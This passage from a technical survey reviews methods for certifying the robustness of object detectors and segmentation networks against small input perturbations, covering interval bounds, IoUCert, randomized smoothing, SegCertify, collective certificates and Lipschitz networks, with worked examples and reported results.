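| 0.0004 | 97.2% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 0.0006 | 75.0% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0008 | 27.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Good results require both tight coordinate intervals and the exact IoU bound. Interval bound propagation alone certified no boxes, whichever IoU bound followed it. The exact bound adds almost nothing to the running time, because computing the coordinate intervals takes far longer.

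Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues call these perturbations "white noise", but the guarantee holds even for the worst possible combination of pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0004 is about a tenth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, so saving the image as an 8-bit file could change it by more than the certificate covers. Certificates for a uniform change in brightness cover larger changes. At 0.004, about one 8-bit step, the exact bound certified 94.4% of boxes and the plain bound 77.8%.

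The network was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. With a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU for one distant view was only 0.34. The smallest runways in the test covered about 70 pixels, roughly 8 by 9, so an error of one pixel per edge uses up most of the tolerance.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues envisage a landing system in which a second network locates the runway's corners within the detected box. At the strictest setting, where every image has to pass, the detector tolerated white noise of 0.0002, but earlier work had certified a corner-finding network only up to 0.00000001. They take the smaller number as the tolerance of the whole system. They call this combination naive, and it doesn't account for the fact that a perturbation can also shift the crop that the second network receives.

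### Verifying larger detectors

Standard detectors usually predict edges indirectly. Many start from anchors, boxes of fixed size and position, and predict offsets that move and resize them. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) shows that converting offset intervals into edge intervals loses information.

For example, suppose the reference is again 10 by 10, the predicted center is uncertain by 1 in each direction, and the width and height are each between 8 and 12. Each edge is then uncertain by 2. If we treat the edges as independent, the box could be as small as 6 by 6, with an IoU of 0.36. But the network cannot output a box smaller than 8 by 8, so the true minimum IoU is 0.64.

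*IoUCert* keeps the limits on center and size and searches for the worst edges that satisfy them. The extreme IoU values must occur where two limits meet, where a limit meets an edge of the reference box, or where the predicted edges coincide with the reference. That gives 13 candidates for the horizontal edges and 13 for the vertical ones, so checking 169 combinations gives the exact IoU range.

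The method also has to handle scores that are known only within bounds. If one box's score lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, either could be the highest. Brückner and colleagues therefore require every box that could have the highest score to overlap the true box enough and to have the right class. If the bounds are too loose to decide this, the method divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

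They report the first formal verification of realistic anchor-based detectors, namely variants of YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and SSD, which, like YOLO, proposes boxes in a single pass. Verification also found a perturbation of one runway image that reduced a YOLOv3 model's IoU from 0.89 to 0.11.

The method handles only images with one object, for which suppression reduces to picking the top-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues also replaced the networks' max-pooling layers, which take a lot of computation to analyse, with averaging layers. They tested 50 correctly detected images per dataset, and verifying one image can take minutes. Newer versions of YOLO use attention layers or work without anchors, and both remain difficult for current verifiers.

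Other formal work is smaller in scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest for verification software, whose benchmarks include a shrunken YOLOv2. The network passes if at least one proposal still detects the object with a score above a threshold. That proposal may not survive suppression, and any number of false boxes may appear elsewhere. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, mention a modified YOLOv2 runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar trained with interval bounds in 2025 and certified on crops of 128 by 128 pixels. *LipSSD* concludes that formal verification does not yet apply to large detectors and datasets.

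The main obstacle is size. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO network that takes 640 by 640 pixel images. They instead sample random perturbations and record how far the network's outputs move. For example, their formula requires just under 2,000 samples to establish, with 99% confidence, that at least 99% of random perturbations keep the outputs within the estimated range.

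They then check suppression for every output in that range. One proposal is enough if it always has the right class, a high enough score and a high enough IoU with the true box, and if every box that could suppress it also has a high enough IoU with the true box. If suppression deletes that proposal, the box that replaces it still overlaps the true box enough.

This covers the complete, unmodified detector, but it is not a robustness certificate, because the final guarantee is about random perturbations and an attacker could choose one from the remaining 1%. The suppression check is valid for every output in its range, so it could form part of a robustness certificate if someone found a way to compute guaranteed ranges for networks of this size.

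### Center smoothing on faces

Center smoothing certifies the Jaccard distance between boxes directly, without intervals for the coordinates. Kumar and Goldstein tested it on MTCNN, a pretrained face detector, with photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They chose fifty test images at random and certified one box per image. If the detector found no face in a noisy copy, they counted the overlap as zero.

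At ε1/σ = 2, the median output radius stayed below 0.2 for every input radius from 0.1 to 0.5. For at least half of the images, the box after a perturbation therefore has an IoU of at least 0.8 with the clean box. The published curves show only the median, so the guarantees for the other images may be much weaker.

The detector had to be extremely consistent under noise to achieve this result. A certificate of 3R̂ below 0.2 requires R̂ below 0.067, so on a typical image more than 9,990 of the 10,000 noisy boxes must have had an IoU above 0.93 with the returned box. The noise was fairly weak, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25, and a face is a large target.

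The guarantee from center smoothing measures overlap with the box that the smoothed detector predicts on the clean image. Chiang and colleagues measured overlap with the true box, so their certified AP also counts errors made on clean images. They also had to certify several objects of many classes at once. A guaranteed IoU of 0.8 on faces and a certified AP of 4% on COCO therefore don't show that center smoothing is the better method.

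### Cars seen by camera and lidar

Self-driving cars often combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that use both sensors. It considers physical perturbations in which the car ahead turns by up to 30° in either direction, or its distance increases from 10 to as much as 15 metres.

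Turning a car changes far too many pixels for ordinary smoothing to cover. Huang and colleagues therefore simulate the scene at steps of 0.1° and use the percentile lemma only for the angles in between. Let M_x be the largest Euclidean distance from any intermediate image to the nearest simulated one, and M_p the same for the point cloud. With noise levels σ_x and σ_p for the two sensors, the ratio ε1/σ in the lemma becomes

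√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²).

Each step needs 1,000 noisy runs, so the whole range of angles needs 600,000. The certificate also depends on the assumption that the distortion within a sufficiently small step is greatest at its ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption on data but did not prove it.

The lemma gives intervals for seven numbers: the three coordinates of the box's center, its width, height and length, and its angle. Because the box can rotate, the 16-box rule no longer applies. *COMMIT* instead divides a lower bound on the shared volume by an upper bound on the combined volume.

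The method computes a lower bound on the shared volume by multiplying the smallest vertical overlap by the smallest overlap on the ground. To find the ground overlap, it draws a convex outline around all possible footprints of the car. It then takes the area of the smallest possible footprint and subtracts the area of the outline that lies outside the true footprint.

Bounding the intersection and union volumes separately is sound but loose. For the 10 by 10 box with edges uncertain by 1, it would divide the smallest intersection, 64, by the largest union, 144, and give 0.44 instead of 0.64. *COMMIT*'s bound is even looser because it uses the outline around all footprints.

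Huang and colleagues tested four detectors on 62 simulated scenes. These results are for rotations of up to 30°, at 95% confidence. "Detected" means a score of at least 0.8, and "located" means an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

| Detector | Sensors | Certified detected | Certified located | Located under attack, after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 3.2% |
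| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 54.8% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 98.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues highlight 100% certified detection and 53% certified IoU, but these figures come from different models. FocalsConv always detects the car but, at the worst angle, never locates it well. CLOCs locates the car much better under attack than its certificate guarantees, which suggests that the bound is loose. For rotations of up to 10°, CLOCs is certified to locate 100% of cars well.

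Robustness depends on how a detector combines the two sensors as well as on whether it uses both. When the distance varied between 10 and 15 metres, CLOCs had a certified IoU of at least 0.5 in 48.4% of scenes, while the other three detectors, including FocalsConv, didn't reach that level in any scene.

### A robust detector without a certificate

Lipschitz-bounded networks are attractive for detection because they avoid the many runs per image that smoothing needs. Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD, a version of SSD with a bounded Lipschitz constant in nearly every layer. They tested it against several attacks in July 2026. The following scores are mean AP over all classes at an IoU threshold of 0.5, under an attack on box positions.

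| Images | Attack size | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | LipSSD, clean | LipSSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (street scenes) | 1 | 79.8 | 27.5 | 76.8 | 70.4 |
| LARD (runways) | 1 | 95.1 | 1.6 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 3 | 78.7 | 2.6 | 56.6 | 33.2 |

LipSSD was much more robust than SSD in all three tests. It lost little clean accuracy on street scenes and runways, but 22 points on Pascal VOC. Training took about twice as long, but running the trained detector adds no overhead.

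Lébé and colleagues give no certificate, naming IoU matching, non-maximum suppression and box regression as the obstacles. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the class scores can change, but not how far the boxes can move, because the final layers that predict box positions are unconstrained. Lébé and colleagues left those layers unconstrained because researchers don't yet know how well Lipschitz networks can perform regression.

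Limiting those layers too would give an interval for every offset, and the methods in *IoUCert* could then use these intervals to compute a guaranteed IoU. Suppression would still need a separate proof. According to Lébé and colleagues, researchers have certified Lipschitz networks for classification and segmentation, but not yet for object detection.

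## Segmentation maps certified pixel by pixel

Segmentation avoids the matching problem that makes boxes hard to certify, because the output always has the same pixels in the same order. Each pixel gets one label from a fixed list, so the smoothing certificate for classifiers applies to each pixel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) combines these certificates in a procedure called SegCertify, which either returns a certified class for a pixel or abstains.

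### Bad pixels and repeated tests

Fischer and colleagues first considered two direct approaches. One treats the whole map as a single label, which fails because two noisy copies of an image almost never produce identical maps. The other certifies each pixel separately and reports the smallest radius.

With the second approach, one unstable pixel can sharply reduce the certified radius of the whole image. Suppose σ = 0.25 and nearly every pixel keeps its class in 99% of noisy copies, which gives each of those pixels a radius of 0.58. If one pixel on the edge of a car is labeled "car" in only 51% of copies, its radius is 0.006, and the whole image gets that radius too. If sampling can't confirm that pixel's majority class, the image gets no certificate.

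The other obstacle is that statistical errors add up across pixels. If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling, an image with a million pixels could have up to 1,000 wrong certificates on average.

Fischer and colleagues demonstrated the first problem on simulated data with 100 components, one of them five times as error-prone as the others. The joint approach failed almost as soon as the error rate rose above zero. The separate approach worked until sampling could no longer confirm a majority for the error-prone component. SegCertify, with 1,000 noisy copies, still certified nearly all the components.

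### How SegCertify works

The user chooses a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1. A pixel deserves a certificate only if its most likely class has a probability above τ under noise. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the base model on a few noisy copies of the image, 10 in the main experiments. Each pixel's most frequent class becomes its guess.
2. Run the base model on n fresh copies, often 100, and count how often each pixel gets its guessed class. All pixels share the same copies.
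3. Convert each count to a p-value, the chance of a count at least this high if the true probability of the class were only τ.
4. Compare the p-values with limits strict enough to keep the chance of even one false certificate in the map below α, here 0.1%.
5. Return the guessed class for every pixel that passes, abstain on the others, and report the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, R is 0.17. This is the classifier's radius with τ in place of p, and it applies to all certified pixels because they all meet the same threshold. No perturbation within that radius can change the majority class of any certified pixel. A pixel that is stable in 99% of copies could have a radius of 0.58 if certified on its own, but here its radius is only 0.17. Raising τ to 0.95 increases the radius to 0.41 but makes the procedure abstain more.

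The theorem as printed is slightly stronger than its proof supports. It states that the smoothed model, including its abstention rule, gives the same output at every certified pixel after a perturbation. But a perturbation could lower a class's probability from 0.76 to 0.51, still a majority but below τ = 0.75. An attacker may therefore be able to make the procedure abstain on a certified pixel. Apart from the small risk of a sampling error in the second run, the attacker cannot change the pixel's class from "road" to "person". Only a class with a probability above 0.91 on the clean image is sure to stay above 0.75.

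### The cost of a million tests

The simplest correction for multiple tests is the Bonferroni method, which divides the allowed risk α equally among the pixels. For a one-megapixel image and α = 0.001, each pixel's test has to pass at a significance level of 0.001/1,000,000, or one in a billion.

If all n copies agree on a pixel, its p-value is τⁿ. With τ = 0.75, a single pixel tested alone needs 25 unanimous copies, while each pixel of the one-megapixel image needs 73. Every tenfold increase in the number of pixels adds only about 8 copies. With τ = 0.95, a single pixel needs 135 copies and each pixel of the image needs 405.

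This calculation also explains why accuracy in Fischer and colleagues' experiments declined gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed. Street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset have 2.1 million pixels, so when τ is above 0.931, a pixel cannot pass even if all 300 copies agree on it.

The correction has a larger effect on pixels that are stable but not unanimous. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel tested alone passes if 89 copies agree, but in the one-megapixel image it needs 98. A pixel whose class has a true probability of 95% would pass more than 99% of the time if tested alone, but only 12% of the time after the correction. With 200 copies, the corrected requirement falls to 184, or 92%, and the same pixel passes about 97% of the time.

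SegCertify normally uses the Holm method, which is never stricter than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, where N is the number of pixels, the second with α/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose m pixels should not be certified. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m pixels are still untested, so the threshold is at most α/m. Wrongly certifying any pixel therefore requires at least one of the m p-values to fall below α/m, which happens with probability at most α.

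Holm's correction usually gains little over Bonferroni's. Even after 90% of a million pixels have passed, the next pixel needs 97 agreeing copies out of 100 instead of 98. In the experiments, switching from Holm to Bonferroni increased abstentions by at most 0.3 percentage points in most settings and by 1.7 points in one. A user who can accept a few false certificates per image can gain more. In simulations with a million components, allowing one error greatly increased the number certified.

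### The first results on real images

In 2021, Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images from Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, and 100 from Pascal Context, a set of everyday photographs with 59 classes. They trained the base model, HRNet, on images with noise of σ = 0.25. At "half scale", the network processed a shrunken copy of the noisy image, and the procedure enlarged the result before certifying it.

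| Images | σ | Radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Certified mean IoU | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, full scale | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% |
| Cityscapes, full scale | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% |
| Cityscapes, half scale | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% |
| Cityscapes, half scale, τ = 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 82% | 0.49 | 16% |
| Pascal Context, full scale | 0.25 | 0.17 | 55% | 0.22 | 22% |
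| Pascal Context, half scale | 0.50 | 0.34 | 36% | 0.10 | 21% |

At full scale, the base model classified 91% of Cityscapes pixels correctly on clean images, so certification reduced accuracy only slightly further. A network trained without noise reached 97%. Shrinking the image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the noise and explains the large difference between the second and third rows.

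The certified mean IoU of 0.59 is slightly higher than the base model's 0.57, partly because of how IoU treats abstentions. A wrongly labelled pixel lowers the IoU of both the true class and the predicted class, while an abstained pixel lowers only that of the true class.

A radius of 0.17 is small for images of this size. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a Cityscapes image, changes each colour value by about a sixtieth of an 8-bit step. Yet in the paper's examples, an attack of size 0.16 badly distorted an ordinary network's segmentation map.

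Certifying one Cityscapes image with smoothing took 93 seconds at full scale, compared with half a second for an ordinary prediction. Massena and colleagues, whose Lipschitz networks are about 600 times faster, consider smoothing unusable for systems that must respond within a second.

Later work tried to avoid training on noise. In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) put a diffusion model, an image generator that can also remove noise, in front of an ordinary segmentation network. On Cityscapes with σ = 0.5, they certified 65% of pixels as correct, compared with 34% for SegCertify. They report an average gain of 21 percentage points across both datasets.

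But that comparison used SegCertify at full scale, where it performs worst under strong noise. At half scale, SegCertify had already reached 86% at the same radius and 82% at a radius of 0.82, while the diffusion method reached 47% at a smaller radius of 0.67. On Pascal Context, the diffusion method still outperforms SegCertify at half scale, with 54% compared with 36%. Its advantage is clearest for networks that were not trained on noise. For an ordinary HRNet on Cityscapes at σ = 0.25, it raised certified accuracy at full scale from 18% to 58%.

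*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applied denoising to medical images. At σ = 1, SegCertify's certified Dice score and IoU fell to zero, while the version with denoising kept high scores. At σ = 0.25, SegCertify was slightly better. Denoising can also blur fine outlines, such as the edge of a skin lesion.

### Coarser labels instead of abstentions

Many pixels can't be certified because the network's predictions are split between related classes. Suppose the network labels a pixel "car" in 55% of noisy copies, "truck" in 40% and "road" in 5%. No class reaches τ = 0.75, so SegCertify abstains, even though the pixel is labeled as a vehicle in 95% of the copies.

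*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) uses this agreement. Its procedure, AdaptiveCertify, arranges labels in a tree in which "bus", for example, belongs to "vehicle", and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". It averages the network's class probabilities over a first batch of noisy copies and finds the gap between each pixel's top two classes. The smaller the gap, the coarser the label it tries to certify. It then draws a fresh batch, replaces each predicted class with its parent at the chosen level, and runs the same tests as SegCertify. It must fix the level before drawing the fresh batch, because choosing whichever label passed would invalidate the test.

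Counting "vehicle" as a full success would be misleading, since a procedure could then label every pixel "something" and score perfectly. Anani and colleagues therefore introduce certified information gain. A correct certified label that covers G of the K possible classes scores

1 − log G / log K,

and a wrong label or an abstention scores zero. With 19 classes, an exact label scores 1, a label that covers two classes scores 0.76 and a label that covers six scores 0.39. The image's score is the average over its pixels.

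They compared the two procedures on 200 images from each of four datasets. These results are for σ = 0.33 and a radius of 0.22:

| Dataset | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 14% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ACDC (streets in bad conditions) | 27% | 22% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Pascal Context | 31% | 26% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
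| COCO-Stuff-10K (171 classes) | 28% | 18% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

AdaptiveCertify never abstains on more pixels than SegCertify with the same samples and guesses, because a parent label occurs at least as often as any of its children. But it can lose information if it assigns a coarse label to a pixel that would have passed with an exact one. The measured gain in information is small because the extra labels are coarse.

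Whether such a label helps depends on the application. Identifying something as a vehicle may be enough for a car's planning system. But the Pascal Context tree groups grass, mountains and sky under "nature", which is too coarse to determine where the car can drive.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, also regard abstentions as a key limitation of SegCertify. A method they tested on Cityscapes left less than 0.1% of pixels uncertified at every radius, compared with 7% to 39% for SegCertify. But like Liu and colleagues' method for YOLO, it guarantees robustness only to most randomly drawn perturbations, so these percentages can't be used to compare the two methods' robustness.

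### Certified explanation maps

An attribution map shows which pixels most influenced a classifier's decision. Small perturbations can change the map drastically even when the predicted class stays the same. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) certifies these maps by treating them as segmentations with two classes. It labels the K% of pixels with the highest scores "important" and the rest "not important", then applies SegCertify's test to each pixel. This works for any attribution method because it needs only the finished maps.

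The tests covered 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs, σ = 0.15 and a radius of 0.10. When applied to the input pixels, several gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, had the most, followed by LRP, which traces the output back through the layers.

A stable map can still be a poor explanation. In one test, Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how many of the certified important pixels lay in the photograph of the class being explained. Two gradient methods, applied to the last layer of the small network ResNet-18, had very high certification rates but did no better than chance, and their maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. RISE and LRP best balanced stability with locating the correct photograph.

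### Many certificates or one distance

Kumar and Goldstein object to certifying pixels individually, arguing that uncertainty accumulates over the separate certificates and often leaves large images with ambiguous pixels. Center smoothing avoids multiple tests by certifying a single distance between the clean and perturbed maps, such as one minus IoU.

Taking more samples can largely offset this accumulation. As the number of noisy copies grows, the share that must agree approaches τ, however many pixels there are. The remaining abstentions are on pixels whose class changes under noise, many of them at object boundaries. On Cityscapes, Anani and colleagues found that SegCertify abstained on 19% of boundary pixels but only 5% of the others. Center smoothing doesn't remove this ambiguity either. If boundaries shift between noisy copies, the maps lie farther apart and the certified distance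 grows.

A single distance also doesn't show where the changes can occur. If a certificate guarantees that at most 2% of a one-megapixel map can change, 20,000 pixels may still change, enough to erase a pedestrian 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. A certificate for each pixel can show that the pedestrian's pixels cannot change and that the uncertified ones lie along a distant hedge. Anani and colleagues make a similar argument about explanation maps, where a few unstable pixels can spoil a score for the whole image.

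Pixel certificates also limit how much of the map can change, since a perturbation within the radius can alter the majority class only at abstained pixels. If SegCertify abstains on 11% of the map, at most 11% can change. This limit is pessimistic because it is based on the assumption that one perturbation could change all of those pixels together, which is not needed for a collective certificate.

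## Segmentation maps certified as a whole

An attacker has to change a segmentation map with a single perturbed image. Suppose that slightly brightening a patch of road turns one pixel from "road" to "pavement", and slightly darkening it turns another from "car" to "road". The attacker can change either pixel, but not both with the same image. Adding up per-pixel certificates counts both pixels as vulnerable, as if the attacker could submit a different image for each one.

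A collective certificate corrects this by changing the order of two operations. Let s(n, x′) be 1 if pixel n keeps its class at x′ and 0 if it does not. The two ways of counting stable pixels are

separately: Σ over n of [ min over x′ of s(n, x′) ]

together: min over x′ of [ Σ over n of s(n, x′) ].

In the example, the separate count is 0 and the joint count is 1. The joint count is never the lower of the two.

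Nobody can check every perturbed image x′, so a proof has to work from a simpler description of each pixel's robustness, and a radius for each pixel is not enough. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* that, if a proof uses only the radii, the number of pixels that one perturbation might change together equals the number that separate perturbations might change. A radius limits a perturbation's size but not its direction, so the radii alone cannot rule out that a single perturbation of size 0.1 changes every pixel whose radius is below 0.1. A better bound has to use either which parts of the image each pixel's prediction depends on or how far the whole output can move.

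### Outputs that depend on part of the input

The first collective certificate used locality and was tested on graphs instead of images. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) certifies graph neural networks that sort scientific papers by topic. Each node is a paper with a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it contains a given word, and each edge is a citation. A two-layer network classifies a paper using only papers at most two citations away, which are its receptive field.

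The method starts from an existing certificate for each node, which gives p, the smallest number of attribute changes that it cannot prove harmless. Only changes inside a node's receptive field count towards its p, because changes outside it do not affect the node. The method then computes the attacker's best plan, which distributes a fixed total number of changes over the graph so that as many nodes as possible reach their p. All the other nodes are certain to keep their labels.

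For example, suppose 100 nodes are split into ten separate groups of ten, each node's receptive field is its own group, and p = 7. The attacker may make 20 changes. If each node is considered separately, none is safe, because 20 is more than 7. But defeating a group takes 7 changes, so the attacker can defeat only two groups at once, and the other 80 nodes are safe.

This is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that all constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it exactly takes too long for large graphs, so Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues relax it by allowing fractions. The attacker can then make half a change or partly defeat a node. This only adds options for the attacker, so the guarantee remains valid but becomes weaker. In the example, 20 changes now defeat 20/7 ≈ 2.86 groups, or 28.6 nodes, and the certificate guarantees 72 nodes instead of 80.

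On Citeseer, a citation graph of 2,110 papers, the average number of attribute deletions that Schuchardt and colleagues could certify rose from 7 to 352. This average gives weight to very large budgets at which only a few nodes are still certified. On Cora-ML, another citation graph, the number of deletions at which at least half of the nodes were certified rose from 6 to 39. The relaxed program took 0.3 seconds on Citeseer and more than five minutes on a graph of 19,717 papers.

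The same reasoning applies to poisoned training data. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies a set of test inputs together, because an attacker who can poison only a fixed number of examples must use the same poisoned examples against every test input.

If every output depends on the whole input, the method gains nothing over separate counting. This can happen even in graphs, because an attacker who may add citations can bring any paper into any receptive field. Segmentation networks often have the same problem, since each pixel's class can depend at least slightly on the entire image.

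### A different noise pattern for each part of the map

Localized smoothing is designed for networks in which each pixel's prediction depends on the whole image but mostly on nearby pixels. It divides the image into a grid and uses a separate noise pattern for each cell, with weak noise in the cell itself to preserve accuracy and stronger noise farther away to make the cell's predictions robust to distant changes. For each cell, it runs the base model on many copies of the image with random noise in that pattern and keeps the majority class for each pixel in the cell. It then assembles the cells into a complete map.

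With uneven noise, a pixel's class is safe as long as

Σ over d of (x′_d − x_d)² / σ_d² < Φ⁻¹(p)²,

where d runs over the input values, σ_d is the noise on each of them, and p is the probability of the majority class. If all the σ_d are equal, this is the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, the safe region is an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions with the most noise. Pixels in different cells have ellipsoids that point in different directions, so leaving one does not necessarily mean leaving the others.

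Suppose the grid has only a left and a right half. The predictions for each half are smoothed with σ = 0.2 on that half and σ = 0.8 on the other, and every pixel has p = 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1. Changing predicted labels in one half takes a perturbation of at least 0.2, while changing labels in both takes at least 0.27 because the attacker has to split the perturbation between them. At a budget of 0.25, the separate certificates guarantee nothing, but the collective certificate guarantees that at least half of the map keeps its labels.

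The optimization has the same form as for graphs. The attacker distributes the squared budget over the cells, and each pixel either stays safe or does not. To keep the problem small, pixels with similar values of Φ⁻¹(p)² share one variable, with the value rounded down. On half-size Cityscapes images, with 24 cells and 2,048 groups per cell, this reduces the number of variables from about two million to about 49,000.

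Schuchardt and colleagues again relax the yes-or-no variables to fractions, and all their results use this version. This can greatly weaken the guarantee. In the two-halves example, the relaxed attacker defeats 83% of the map at a budget of 0.25, which leaves a guarantee for 17% instead of 50%. At a budget of 0.15, which is too small to change any pixel, the relaxed attacker still partly defeats 30%. The method therefore first sets aside every pixel that would survive even if the attacker used the whole budget on the pixel's most sensitive cell, and optimizes only over the rest.

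For one model with a 3 by 5 grid, tested on photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, the separate certificates gave no guarantees beyond an input radius of 0.45, while solving the collective problem extended the guarantees to 1.15. In one comparison, localized smoothing had a mean IoU about 6 percentage points higher than SegCertify's and a slightly larger average certified radius.

But each of the 15 cells needs its own noisy copies, and in that comparison localized smoothing used 15 times as many copies as SegCertify. When both used the same number, SegCertify combined accuracy and robustness better in most settings. On Cityscapes, localized smoothing did worse even with 24 times as many copies, except for models with a mean IoU below 0.21. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: they had not trained these models on localized noise, the grid may not match what the network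 relies on, and the network, DeepLabV3, is designed to draw on distant parts of the image.

The sampling is also slow. One Cityscapes image took 1,204 seconds for 153,600 noisy copies, plus 2.8 seconds for each optimization.

The same paper tested center smoothing on segmentation, with the number of changed pixels as the distance. For a network that processed each quarter of the image separately, both SegCertify and localized smoothing achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness than center smoothing. Center smoothing doesn't identify which pixels change, so its certified accuracy has to assume that every changed pixel was originally correct.

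### One bound on all the scores

Massena and colleagues obtain a collective certificate without sampling or locality. They use a Lipschitz network with constant L, so a perturbation of size ε1 moves the whole output, meaning the scores of every class at every pixel, by at most L·ε1 in Euclidean distance. The squared changes across all pixels therefore add up to at most (L·ε1)².

Each pixel has the same certified radius R as a Lipschitz classifier, the gap between its top two scores divided by √2 · L, with R = 0 for pixels that are already wrong. Changing the pixel's class requires moving its scores by at least L·R. An attacker can therefore change a set of pixels together only if

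R₁² + R₂² + … ≤ ε1².

Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem, the task of packing as much value as possible into a limited capacity. Knapsack problems are hard in general, but here every pixel has the same value, so the best strategy is to add pixels in order of increasing radius. The method does this until the next pixel would push the sum of squared radii above ε1².

For example, let 100 correctly classified pixels each have a radius of 0.05, with a budget of 0.1. If the pixels are counted separately, none is certified, because 0.05 is less than 0.1. But changing one pixel's prediction uses at least 0.05² = 0.0025 of the squared budget, 0.1² = 0.01, so at most 4 predictions can change together, and the certified accuracy is 96%.

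The difference grows with image size. For a map of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at the same budget, the joint bound can guarantee 90% accuracy even if the weakest tenth of the pixels have radii of only about 0.0003, which are too small to be useful as separate certificates.

The same sum gives the budget needed for a chosen amount of damage. Pushing the accuracy of the 100 pixels below 80% means changing 21 of them, which takes a budget of at least √(21 × 0.0025), or about 0.23. (The printed formula for pixel accuracy counts the 80% that should survive instead of the 20% that may fail. It would give 0.45, which is not a valid guarantee.)

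A user can also apply the calculation to one predicted object at a time, without knowing the true labels. Massena and colleagues do this for polyps, computing the budget needed to change at least 90% of a predicted polyp's pixels. This partly answers the objection that a bound for the whole map doesn't show where the changes can occur.

Massena and colleagues modified DeepLabV3, a convolutional network with no attention layers, to keep L at 1. They constrained the weights to be orthogonal, so that a linear layer can rotate its input but not stretch it. They also divided the result by N wherever the network added N branches together, and by √N wherever it concatenated them.

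### Missed objects and class IoU

The certified accuracy of a whole map can be high even if an attack removes a small object from it. To bound the missed-object rate (the false negative rate from the polyp example), the method sorts only the object's true pixels and assumes the attacker uses the whole budget on them. If 10 of the 100 pixels in the example are a polyp, all 4 changes can fall on it, so the certified bound on the missed-object rate is 40%.

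This calculation produced the polyp results described earlier, including the certified rate of 61% at an input radius of 0.1. The rate rises to 77% at 0.2. The average budget needed to make the network miss 70% of a polyp's pixels is at least 0.42, and for 95% it is at least 0.68. These guarantees are weak, because a perturbation of size 0.1 spread evenly over a 256 by 256 colour image changes each value by only about a seventeenth of an 8-bit step. Massena and colleagues don't give the rate without an attack alongside these figures, so they don't show how much of the 61% comes from ordinary errors. The results vary greatly between images. In one example, the network missed 1% of the polyp on the clean image, and the certified rate at 0.25 was only 14%.

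Bounding the IoU of one class is harder because an attacker can lower it in two ways. If the class has S true pixels, then

IoU = (S − missed pixels) / (S + false pixels).

The attacker can erase true pixels, which reduces the numerator, or add false ones, which increases the denominator. The attacker erases a pixel by closing the gap between the class's score and the runner-up's, and adds one by closing the gap between the winning class's score and that of the class under attack.

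The method tries every split of the budget between erasing pixels and adding false ones. For each number of erased pixels, it erases those with the smallest radii and uses the remaining budget to add false pixels, also starting with the smallest radii. It reports the lowest IoU it finds. Suppose 10 of the 100 pixels show a person, and every pixel again has a radius of 0.05. Erasing 4 pixels gives an IoU of 6/10 = 0.6, while adding 4 gives 10/14, or about 0.71. If the person's pixels instead have a radius of 0.1 and the background pixels 0.02, the budget allows either 1 erased pixel or 25 false ones. Erasing then gives an IoU of 0.9, and adding gives 10/35, or about 0.29.

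For the "person" class on Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues computed these bounds for the whole test set in 38 seconds:

| Input radius | Certified IoU of "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.025 | 21.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.075 | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |

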